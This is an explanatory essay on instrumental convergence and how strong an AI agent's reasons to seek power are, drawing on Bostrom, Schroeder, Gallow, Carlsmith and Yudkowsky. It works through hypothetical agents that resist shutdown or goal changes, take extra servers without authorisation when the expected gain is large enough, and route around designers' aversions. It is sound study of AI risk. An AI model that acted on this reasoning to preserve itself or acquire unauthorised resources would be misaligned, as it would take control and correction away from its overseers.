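# Instrumental Convergence: How Strong Are an AI Agent's Reasons to Seek Power?

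## What instrumental convergence claims, and why a reason can exist yet be weak

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims have reasons to do many of the same things as means to those aims. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that makes paperclips will each probably achieve more if it keeps running, has more computing power and can stop people from changing its aims. Writers on AI risk use the thesis to argue that a sufficiently capable AI agent would seek power over people almost regardless of what its designers had asked it to do.

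The thesis depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. On most accounts, promoting a goal means making its achievement more likely, though philosophers dispute the details.

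### Orthogonality and convergence

The standard statement of instrumental convergence comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, not what is easy to build, and it allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

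Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could plan superbly without whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths and act on them. So even if some intelligent machines would act on moral truths, others might not, and their skill at planning would still make them powerful.

If goals can be almost anything, we can infer very little about what a machine wants from its intelligence. Bostrom thinks we can still predict some of its behaviour. We might know what goal its designers managed to give it, or which human brain it copies. If we know neither, we can ask what would help with nearly any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A convergent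 instrumental reason is an instrumental reason that an agent would have with almost any final goal.

Stephen Omohundro anticipated the idea in two 2008 papers, which Bostrom calls pioneering. Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic AI drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarise his argument as saying that AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to amass computing power and other resources, so even a harmless goal could have harmful side effects. Bostrom keeps the idea but drops the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns, for example, and doing so helps with most of what they want by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to do it.

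### The five convergent values

Bostrom lists five things that help an agent achieve almost any goal, including self-preservation. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it if it is still around to act. So even if the agent doesn't fear death or value its existence in itself, it would still care "to some degree" about surviving under a fairly wide range of conditions.

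Another instrumental goal is for an agent to preserve its final goals. An agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if its future self wants something else, so it has a reason now to prevent the change. Bostrom regards this goal as more basic than survival for software that can copy itself, since a copy with the same goals will do just as well. But an agent can sometimes have a reason to change its final goals. For example, it might gain by adopting a new final goal of honouring its commitments, provided that others could verify the change and would then trust it in a bargain.

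Cognitive enhancement, the third value, improves an agent's decisions, but it takes time, effort and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for it. A sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock for life, when it has less use for it. By contrast, Bostrom argues that an agent with fairly unbounded goals would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if it were in a position to become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it likes.

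Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs. This too takes effort, because the agent must obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it to what it already has. Resources, the last of the five, are useful for much the same reasons as technology. Matter, energy and computing time can serve almost any goal once an agent has the means to convert them. Bostrom argues that a technologically advanced agent could also acquire them with very little effort, because building and launching a single self-replicating space probe could begin the settlement of a large part of the universe. An agent might then find expansion worthwhile even if it had only marginal uses for what it gained. It might not if it lacked such technology or if equally powerful rivals had got there first.

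The best-known illustration combines several of these. Imagine a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. This goal is open-ended, since the agent can always calculate more digits, and more hardware would help it do so. People might switch the machine off or alter its goal, and they are also made of matter that it could use. Bostrom concludes that in many situations such an agent would have a convergent instrumental reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people while that yielded the most digits, but once it expected more digits from destroying humanity, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn".

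### The rule that links goals to reasons

The step from "resources help with almost any goal" to "almost any agent has a reason to acquire resources" requires a rule connecting goals with reasons. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin explicitly states the rule that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, I have an instrumental reason to open my umbrella if I want to stay dry and the umbrella is sound, but not if it is full of holes or I would rather get wet.

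According to Sharadin, almost everyone who writes about instrumental reasons accepts some version of the rule that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes its goals. Bostrom's argument combines this rule with the claim that acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are. It follows that almost every superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources. The argument is valid, and Sharadin rejects its conclusion by disputing the claim about resources, not the rule.

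Philosophers have made the same kind of argument about people. John Rawls held that there are "primary goods" which any rational and reasonable person would want, whatever their idea of a good life, and built a theory of justice partly on them. On a common reading of Kant, we have reason to want a world in which people help one another because any limited being will sometimes need help, whatever it is trying to do. Sharadin points out that these earlier arguments were cheerful, since they gave everyone a reason to do something good.

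### Why the rule leaves weight open

The rule determines whether an agent has an instrumental reason to act, but not how strong that reason is. Suppose one action would raise the chance of achieving a goal from 50 per cent to 90 per cent, and another would raise it from 50 per cent to 50.0001 per cent. Both promote the goal in the ordinary probabilistic sense, so the agent has an instrumental reason to do either. The rule also leaves out how much the agent cares about this goal compared with its other goals, and how much the action would hinder them.

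The weight, or strength, of a reason is how much it counts relative to the same agent's other reasons when the agent makes a choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, the promise matters more and she should go, though she still has a reason to stay at home. A reason is weak if small opposing reasons are enough to outweigh it, and strong if it still decides the choice when substantial reasons oppose it.

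Mark Schroeder (2007) argues in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* that a reason can be very weak and still exist. He imagines a driver who wants to be home by six and can choose among three roads. The first is ugly but certain to get the driver home in time. The second is pretty but certain to make the driver late. The third is as pretty as the second and offers an even chance of arriving in time. The driver clearly has some reason to take the third road, since it is better than the second for punctuality and equal to it for scenery. If the chance drops to one in three, one in four or one in a hundred, the third road is still better than the second, though by less each time, so the driver must still have some reason to take it.

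Schroeder's extreme example is that you have a reason to eat your car. The claim sounds false at first. It sounds slightly less absurd once you hear that the reason is that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. It becomes nearly acceptable when Schroeder adds that this reason is about as poor as a reason can be, so poor that you ought not even to deliberate about the matter. The claim sounds false because we usually mention reasons so that others can take account of them, and listeners therefore assume that any reason we mention is worth some attention. They assume this more strongly when we don't say what the reason is, because there is some reason or other for almost anything, and saying only that would be uninformative.

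Schroeder develops the view at length in his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this part of it "reasons are cheap" and retells the car example with "valuable nutrients" in place of iron. The reviewer thinks Schroeder explains compellingly, given his premises, why such claims sound false, but disputes his separate account of what determines a reason's weight.

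Some philosophers, however, deny that hunger gives you even a tiny reason to kill yourself, although doing so would end your hunger pangs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) has another case, which suggests a way to tell a very weak reason from no reason at all. A doctor is already certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve the pain. A further drug would change the chemistry by which the relief comes about, but the patient would be no better off. If the doctor had a slight reason to give the further drug, that reason should prevail once the drawbacks were small enough. It never does, however small they are, which suggests that there was no reason. By the same test, someone short of iron seems to have a weak reason to eat a car, because the iron would presumably settle the matter if eating the car involved no harm, effort or loss of a vehicle.

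The car example also shows that a reason's breadth, meaning the share of possible goals that give an agent that reason, tells us little about its weight. Nearly everyone needs iron to stay healthy, and health helps with nearly everything people want. By the linking rule, the reason to eat a car is therefore a convergent instrumental reason among human beings. It is about as broad as any that Bostrom lists, but it has no effect on what anyone does.

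### Why this matters for AI

Bostrom's conclusion about the pi-calculating agent concerns what the agent has a reason to do. To predict what it will do, we also need to know which of its reasons is strongest. Money would serve many of my goals, but it does not follow that I would rob a bank if I could get away with it. David Thorstad (2026) uses this example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* to argue that an AI agent that finds power useful may also care about things that seizing power would destroy.

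Bostrom recognizes that a reason can exist yet be weak. The convergence thesis includes a prediction that agents will pursue the five values, and the discussion of enhancement, technology and resources repeatedly notes the drawbacks of pursuing them. One footnote shows how a very weak reason could govern an agent's conduct. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, and has made them, could use more resources to check that it counted correctly, then to check again, and so on. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as nothing else it could do would serve its goal better. A modest reason to stop, such as a small penalty for using electricity, would eventually end the checking. A weak reason can therefore be dangerous in an agent that has no competing reason, but designers may be able to counter it with modest measures that would not overcome a strong one.

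Authors also use "convergent" to make claims of different strengths. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a type of strategy convergent if, for most goals with a compact description, the best policy is likely to be of that type. This is a claim about which option is best, which is more than the linking rule can establish. Even then, the best policy might be only slightly better than the alternatives. Sharadin asks only whether dangerous convergent reasons exist, following what Sharadin takes to be the usual practice, and remarks in a footnote that any such reasons are probably very weak.

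Forecasting an agent's behaviour from its reasons also requires assuming that the agent responds to them roughly as it should. Schroeder calls a reason weighty if it ought to count for a lot in deliberation, but a muddled agent might ignore such a reason entirely. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to respond well to their reasons more often, because they are more likely to recognise what would actually serve their goals.

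There are four main views on how strong an AI agent's reasons to seek power are. The first is that they are strong by default, so a capable agent will act on them unless somebody prevents it. Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" fits this view. Sharadin holds that the reasons are mostly absent, because many goals are no more likely to be achieved with extreme resources than with moderate ones. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that nobody has shown that agents would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. The fourth view is that the strength of the reasons depends on circumstances, such as how much power an agent could actually get and what else it could do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, provides a basis for this view by finding "an element of truth" in the convergence claim while doubting how much it predicts.

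## How the weight of an instrumental reason is measured

The four views disagree about how strong an agent's reasons to seek power are, so judging between them requires a way to compare reasons. The usual way comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it should choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is that an agent ought to maximise expected utility. Some rival theories allow an agent to avoid risk for its own sake or to have goals it can't compare, but expected utility theory gives "strong reason" a definite meaning.

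### Value times a difference in probability

An agent's utility function assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. To find the expected utility of an action, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability if the agent acts that way, then add the results. Decision theorists disagree about how to understand "if the agent acts that way", but the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that in both main schools, the agent should maximise a sum of this form.

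Suppose that the utility of an outcome is simply the total value of the goals that the agent achieves in it. Then, for each goal, the reason to do A rather than B has a weight of

value of the goal × [P(goal if A) − P(goal if B)]

The weight of an instrumental reason to choose option A over option B is positive if A makes the goal more likely and negative if B does. The weights for all the agent's goals add up to the expected utility of A minus that of B, so the agent should prefer A if the total is positive.

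Suppose Schroeder's driver values getting home by six at 10 and pretty scenery at 6. An ugly road that is certain to get the driver home on time has an expected utility of 10. A pretty road with an even chance of getting there on time has an expected utility of 5 + 6 = 11, so the driver should take it. If that chance falls to one in a hundred, the pretty road's expected utility is only 6.1, and the driver should take the ugly road. The driver's reason to take this pretty road rather than an equally pretty one that is certain to be late then has a weight of 6.1 − 6 = 0.1.

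The formula also covers goals that an agent can achieve to different degrees. For an agent that values every digit of pi equally, we can treat "at least one digit", "at least two digits" and so on as separate goals of equal value. The weights then add up to the difference in the expected number of digits, which could be enormous. A limited goal can't produce such large weights. If an agent wants only a stick of gum and already has a 95 per cent chance of getting it, nothing it does can add more than 5 per cent of the gum's value. An open-ended goal doesn't have to produce huge weights, though. If each further digit is worth half as much as the one before, all the later digits together are worth no more than the first.

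### Why the numbers mean nothing on their own

The driver's 10 for punctuality means something only in comparison with the 6 for scenery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains why by describing how to find such numbers, using a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. Suppose you would rather visit Cardiff than Bangkok, and Bangkok than Amsterdam. To find out how much you prefer each to the next, we offer you a choice between Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. If you are indifferent when the lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up your scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

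The method lets us choose the numbers at the two ends of the scale. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences. More generally, we can add any constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiply them all by any positive number, without changing what the agent should do.

Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities doesn't change the weight of a reason, because a weight is a difference between two expected utilities and the constant cancels out. Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant scales every weight by the same factor. We can therefore say that an agent's reason to gather resources is a third as strong as its reason to follow an instruction, but we can't call a strength of 0.3 large on its own.

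We also can't compare weights between agents. Two people might have the same preferences about the holidays, and about lotteries over them, even though the options range from "living hell to a dream come true" for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other. Similarly, on this measure, it is meaningless to say that a paperclip-making machine wants computing power more than a theorem-proving machine does. We can only ask what each machine would give up to get it.

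Knowing how an agent ranks outcomes isn't enough to find the weights. In an example from the same entry, one pair of prospects has utilities of 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. If each member of a pair is equally likely, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 doesn't change the ranking of the four prospects, but it raises the second pair's average to 5, which is higher than the first pair's. So if all we know is that an agent would rather have more resources than fewer, we can't infer what risks it would take to get them.

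### Having something and pursuing it

Gallow argues that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence makes two claims, and that the inference from the first to the second is doubtful. The first is that having resources, technology and so on would probably be valuable to a superintelligent agent. The second is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take to secure, even ignoring the chance of failure.

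The value of having something depends on how much better the agent would do with it than without it. The value of pursuing it also depends on what the attempt would require, how likely it is to fail, what happens if it does, and what the agent could do instead. Only the value of pursuing something predicts how a rational agent will behave. Gallow complains that people often say an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power, defend this as a claim about how useful power would be to have, and then treat it as a prediction that the AI will seek power.

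Some definitions of power make it too easy to establish that having power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any drawbacks, then it is useful to have, but so are birthday candles without any drawbacks. If power means having more options, it isn't always worth having, because more options take longer to consider and other people may resent you for having them.

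A means to an end can be a poor choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the flight costs more than the job would pay. In another case from the literature on instrumental rationality, Kenny needs to bake both a loaf and a cake. Baking a giant loaf is one way to bake a loaf, but it would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake. An agent that gathers resources for a task could make the same mistake if gathering them used up the time or trust that the task required.

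The reason to take a means can be weaker than the reason to want the end, even when the means is necessary. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and must accept the commission to do so, but is very unlikely to write the review after accepting. Professor Dispatch is in the same position but would almost certainly write it. Procrastinate plausibly has less reason than Dispatch to accept. Similarly, if an AI agent needed a larger computer to finish a proof but would probably fail even with one, its reason to get the computer would be much weaker than its reason to want the proof.

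The difference between having resources and pursuing them would hardly matter if a superintelligent agent could acquire them with only minor drawbacks. Gallow argues that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be minor is assuming something about what the agent wants, which the orthogonality thesis is supposed to rule out. This is right about some drawbacks, such as an agent's dislike of taking what isn't its own. It is less convincing about the risk that an attempt will go wrong and ruin the agent's main project. Nearly any agent would want to avoid that risk, whatever its project, and a more capable agent could often reduce it.

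### A task and some extra servers

Suppose an AI agent has a task, where success has a value of 1 and failure has a value of 0. If the agent starts now, it will succeed with probability 0.95. With some extra servers, it would succeed with probability 0.99. Having the servers is therefore worth 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04, or 4 per cent of the difference in value between success and failure.

But the agent doesn't have the servers and would have to seek them. Suppose the attempt has a 5 per cent chance of making it fail the task, perhaps because somebody notices and shuts it down, and that otherwise it gets the servers. If it seeks them, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, which is lower than its 0.95 chance without them. So the agent should do the task without seeking the servers, even though they would help and it cares only about succeeding.

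If the chance of losing the task is only 1 per cent, seeking the servers gives 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, an improvement of 0.0301, so an agent that cared only about the task would seek them. The break-even risk is just over 4 per cent. We have also assumed that the attempt always gets the servers unless it loses the task. If it got them only half the time and otherwise left the agent where it started, the improvement at a 1 per cent risk would shrink to about 0.01.

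Now suppose that the agent is also averse to acquiring things without authorisation, and would accept a drop of five percentage points in its chance of success to avoid doing so. Taking the servers at a 1 per cent risk now has a net value of 0.0301 − 0.05 = −0.0199, so the agent leaves them alone. It would do so even if there were no risk, because the servers can add at most 0.04.

An aversion of this size is enough here because the agent is very likely to succeed without the servers. The table below shows how the value of the servers changes as that chance falls, while the chance of success with them stays at 0.99.

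| Chance of success without the servers | Value of having them | Value of seeking them at a 5% risk | Value of seeking them at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.04 | −0.0095 | +0.0301 |
| 0.90 | +0.09 | +0.0405 | +0.0801 |
| 0.50 | +0.49 | +0.4405 | +0.4801 |

An agent that starts with a 90 per cent chance and faces a 1 per cent risk will take the servers despite the aversion. An agent that starts with a 50 per cent chance will take them at either level of risk. Higher stakes can also outweigh the aversion. If the original task were worth 10 rather than 1 and the aversion remained at 0.05, the agent would gain 0.301 from the 1 per cent gamble, far more than the aversion. So a designer who wants to rely on such an aversion needs to know how strong it is compared with what the agent stands to gain.

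### Is weight proportional to desire?

Philosophers disagree about whether to weigh an instrumental reason by multiplying the value of a goal by a difference in probability. The disagreement arose within the Humean theory of reasons, the view that all our reasons depend on our desires. In Schroeder's standard example, there will be dancing at a party tonight. This is a reason for Ronnie, who loves to dance, to go, and a reason for Bradley, who can't stand dancing, to stay away. Ronnie's reason would seem to get stronger if he came to love dancing more, and weaker if there were plenty of other places to dance. Schroeder uses the term "proportionalism" for the view that a reason's weight increases with the strength of the desire and with how well the action promotes it.

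Schroeder accepts the Humean theory but rejects proportionalism, partly because of what it implies about people with strange or horrible desires. In his examples, Aunt Margaret wants to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars, for which she will need to build her own spacecraft, and Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer. If the weight of a reason is proportional to desire, and each wants this above all else, then Aunt Margaret ought to start building her spacecraft and Cousin Lucille ought to start staking out victims. Schroeder prefers to say that both have reasons, but very poor ones.

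Schroeder also wants to explain how everyone could have a weighty reason not to murder, whatever they want. He suggests that behaving morally might promote nearly any desire at least slightly, so that everyone has some reason to do it. Under proportionalism, however, these reasons would often be as weak as the driver's reason to take a road with a minuscule chance of getting home in time. In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010), Schroeder replies to both problems mainly by distinguishing what there is reason to do from how weighty the reason is.

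If proportionalism is true, a reason's breadth adds nothing to its weight. Everyone's reason to behave morally would be a convergent instrumental reason, and Schroeder has to give up proportionalism to make that reason weighty.

On Schroeder's own account, how much weight an agent ought to place on a reason depends on further reasons. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle. This gives you a good reason to believe that he stole the book. If Tom has an identical twin, you should place less weight on what you saw. If the twins' mother says that the other twin is in Bangkok, you should restore some of that weight, unless she is a notorious liar. The strength of your evidence depends on all these considerations, not on the strength of your desires.

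Proportionalism still has defenders. Evers (2014), in *In Defence of Proportionalism*, argues that Schroeder's arguments don't refute it. He thinks it has other problems, though, and proposes instead that an agent's preferences determine the overall strength of its reasons. Rieder (2016), in *Why I'm still a proportionalist*, replies that the view is the intuitive one for a Humean, and that Schroeder has shown neither a serious problem with it nor a better alternative.

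The proportional measure is more useful for predicting what an AI agent will do, even if Schroeder is right about what weight is. If Aunt Margaret wants that scene on Mars above all else and is good at pursuing what she wants, we should expect her to build a spacecraft, though Schroeder may well be right that her reason to do so is poor. Likewise, if a machine chooses by maximising expected utility, learning that it ought to place little weight on its reason to seize the servers should not reassure us.

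### More likely than what?

Measuring a reason's weight by a rise in probability requires a baseline. Matthew Bedke considers the options in *Ends to Means* (Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, 2017). Suppose you want to finish a paper, and your chance of finishing is 0.75 if you stay at home, 0.5 if you go to the park and 0.25 if you go to the movies. On this measure, how much reason you have to go to the park depends on the baseline.

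One way to measure the weight is to compare the park with the average of your other options. That average is also 0.5, so you would have no reason to go to the park. But if your chance of finishing at home fell to 0.74, you would have a slight reason to go. Bedke thinks this makes the reason depend too much on how good your best option is. Another way is to measure from zero, so that any action that leaves you some chance of finishing counts as a means. You would then have some reason to go to the movies, even though that is the worst thing you could do for the paper. Bedke prefers to measure from the worst available action. If finishing the paper is worth 1, your reason to go to the movies then has a weight of 0, your reason to go to the park 0.25 and your reason to stay at home 0.5. Bedke admits to being "conflicted", because the weight of a reason now depends on which other actions are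 available, and regards the zero baseline as a close second.

The choice of baseline doesn't affect what you should do, as long as you use the same baseline for every option. Staying at home beats going to the park by 0.25 whether you measure from zero or from the movies. But the baseline can greatly affect how strong a reason sounds. Suppose that the agent in the server example could also delete all its work, which would leave it no chance of completing the task. Measured from that option, its reason to seek the servers at a 1 per cent risk has a weight of 0.9801, which sounds overwhelming, but its reason to start the task at once has a weight of 0.95. Its reason to seek the servers rather than start at once has a weight of only 0.0301, and this contrastive reason is the one that matters when it chooses between them.

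Bedke also argues that we should measure how much an action raises the chance of achieving the end, not the chance that the action will help bring it about. Suppose a rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead, and an interceptor already in the air has an even chance of stopping it. You could fire a second interceptor, which would raise the chance of stopping the warhead to 0.75, or send an electromagnetic pulse, which would raise it to 0.7. The pulse would act first and has a 0.4 chance of being what stops the warhead. The second interceptor has a 0.25 chance, because it can stop the warhead only if the first one misses. You should still fire the second interceptor. Similarly, an agent with extra servers might use them in nearly every successful run, even though it would have succeeded in most of those runs without them.

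Reasons against an action fit into Bedke's account as "anti-ends", things that an agent has ultimate reason not to bring about. Unauthorised acquisition is an anti-end with a negative value of 0.05, and its probability goes from 0 to 1 if the agent takes the servers. But Bedke warns that we can't always add the weights up. Staying at home might make you more likely to finish your paper and more likely to grade your students' papers, but you are unlikely to do both. Adding the weights still gives the right total if you value each separately, but if you mainly want to have done both, we have to assign a value to the combination. Some reasons may also work as constraints that rule an action out, however strong the reasons for it are. An agent under such a constraint would leave the servers alone even if it had almost no chance of completing the task without them.

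### Four things that "weak" can mean

A writer who calls an AI agent's reason to seek power weak may mean that the expected gain is small. When the risk is 1 per cent, for example, the servers improve the agent's prospects by about 3 per cent of what is at stake in the task. But the agent will still take them if it has no reason not to.

A writer who calls an instrumental reason weak often means that small opposing reasons would outweigh it. Whether they would depends on what else the agent cares about as well as on the size of the improvement. A three per cent improvement on an important goal can outweigh strong opposing reasons, as it does when the task is worth 10. An action that raises the chance of achieving a trivial goal from 0 to 1 might still be outweighed by almost anything else the agent wants.

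A reason can also be weak in breadth, meaning that few possible goals would give an agent that reason. Hardly anyone has Cousin Lucille's reason to sharpen her axe. On the proportional view, it is still a powerful reason for her, and it would be just as powerful if no one else had it.

Gallow calls an act convergent in a "weak sense" if an agent with unknown desires has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. With ten options, an 11 per cent chance is enough. According to Gallow, most items on Bostrom's list fail even this test when we treat the agent's desires as random. Passing it wouldn't show that the agent was likely to choose the act. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they favour round numbers, but both answers are unlikely.

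Gallow's test measures how confident an observer should be about an agent's choice, not how strongly the agent's reasons favour it. An agent that prefers taking the servers by 0.0001 counts as much towards the 11 per cent as one that prefers it by 0.9, even though a tiny fine would change only the first agent's choice.

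## The case that the reasons are strong by default

Some writers expect any sufficiently capable AI agent to seek power over people unless someone prevents it. Bostrom gave this view its philosophical basis, and its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, restated it for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Hiscott, 2025), their main conclusion is that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default.

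The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated the view more cautiously in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power. Carlsmith hypothesizes that if such a system plans in pursuit of objectives its designers did not intend, we should expect it, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances.

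Carlsmith's example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but people can correct it. The system becomes much more dangerous if it hacks into other computers to work out how to supply that one town, or resists when people try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith expects capable planners to go from the first kind of misbehaviour to the second because power is useful for achieving objectives, "almost by definition".

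Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. Training might produce a grid system that never considers plans for gaining power. But such a system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, yet consistently overlook this when planning. Carlsmith thinks this sounds like "a delicate dance", though it might prove easy in practice. He also lists this part of his argument among those most likely to mislead, because it assumes the system plans reliably enough for us to predict its behaviour from its objectives. Thorstad disputes the argument on other grounds.

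### An agent that doesn't care about people

The simplest argument for the strong view is that an agent indifferent to people has almost no reason to leave them what they need. Yudkowsky illustrates it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) with a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth takes up less than half a billionth of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the agent's energy by less than half a billionth. Bernard Arnault would lose the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune by giving you $77. He could easily afford to, but he won't unless the gift would achieve something he wants.

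If the agent values energy in proportion to its quantity, its reason to close the gap has a weight of 0.00000000045, where 1 is the value of all the Sun's energy. This reason is extremely weak, but it is decisive because the agent has no reason to leave the gap open. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog*, which presents a formal paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, says that a system can have reasons to compete with its operators merely because it is indifferent to their goals.

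An offer to trade may not give the agent a reason to spare people, because it might gain more by taking their resources. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. By specialising and trading, Freedonia can cut the labour it needs from 26 hours to 25, and Sylvania from 50 hours to 45. This shows that Freedonia does better by trading than by not trading, but not that it does better by trading than by taking Sylvania's land. Similarly, a superintelligence would gain from buying our goods only if we could do more for it with our sunlight than it could do with the same sunlight itself, and Yudkowsky thinks that would be rather odd.

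The best reply to this argument is that the agent might not be indifferent to us. If it valued our survival at a billionth of the value of all the Sun's energy, its reason to leave the gap would be more than twice as strong as its reason to close it. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent that wanted to keep us alive would need very little energy to do so. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or about 800 gigawatts in total, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He and his critics can therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether an AI agent would care about us even slightly.

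Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for considerate behaviour, so these systems are more likely to care about people to some degree than an agent with random goals would be. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares doubts that this concern would take the right form. He argues that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds work, and that a very different mind would probably develop a version we wouldn't recognise as nice. For instance, an agent might be fond of cheerful human conversation and find that it could produce more of it without any humans. The agent would also have to give up more than a little sunlight to spare people if they could interfere with its plans or build a rival to it.

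Designers could also try to give the agent an opposing reason, such as an aversion to harming people. The reason to close the gap is so weak that it should be easy to outweigh. But Arbital describes a "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. When designers make one harmful plan unattractive, the agent may switch to the most similar plan that they didn't think of. For example, an agent that wants to have an off-switch might build a successor without one. If so, designers need an aversion that covers the right plans, because making it stronger won't help with the plans it leaves out.

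In a later paper, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith points out that an agent can easily get around its aversions only if it has many routes to power. If it could take over only by hacking data centres and lying to people, even a fairly crude aversion to hacking and lying might stop it. He also considers it an open empirical question whether developers can shape an agent's motives well enough.

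### Open-ended goals make the reason strong

With an open-ended goal, the reason to take resources can be strong as well as unopposed. In an Arbital example, an unopposed superintelligence could make 10^55 paperclips by turning all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Suppose it could make 10^30 by trading and respecting people's property. Its reason to seize everything rather than trade would then have a weight of 10^55 − 10^30 paperclips, which is almost 10^55. Even if it valued respecting property as much as a trillion trillion paperclips, it would still seize everything.

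The strong view is most convincing if we can expect AI agents to have open-ended goals. Yudkowsky thinks they will, because a goal that concerns the whole world is simpler than one with extra conditions that limit it in space, time and effort. He also argues that if training gives an agent a hundred different preferences, more energy will probably always help it satisfy at least one of them a little better.

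A preference that more energy always helps satisfy gives an agent some reason to get more, but the reason may be weak. If this preference makes up a hundredth of what the agent cares about, and the energy of one power station can satisfy nearly all of it, then the rest of the Sun's energy adds very little.

Carlsmith considers the time horizon of an agent's goals "a weak point in the classic arguments". Developers want agents that can run a company or make money over the next year, so they have a reason to build agents that care about outcomes a year away. This doesn't show that the agents will care about what happens to distant galaxies over billions of years.

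### Limited goals and endless checking

Giving the agent a limited goal may not avoid the problem, as Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips suggests. He makes the same argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group guide to the relevant chapter, gives a version with ten paperclips.

Suppose having ten paperclips is worth 1 to the agent, and it is 99.9 per cent sure it has them. With a planet's worth of computers and measuring equipment, it could find and correct nearly any mistake and raise its chance of success to 99.9999 per cent. The gain is 0.999999 − 0.999 = 0.000999, or about a thousandth of the value of the goal. After that, more resources could add at most a millionth.

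An agent that wants paperclips, and doesn't value certainty for its own sake, gains from recounting them only because it might correct a mistake. Bostrom notes in his 2012 paper that, in standard models, information that could never affect what an agent does is worthless to it. If the agent had no more wire and couldn't replace a missing paperclip, it would have no reason to recount.

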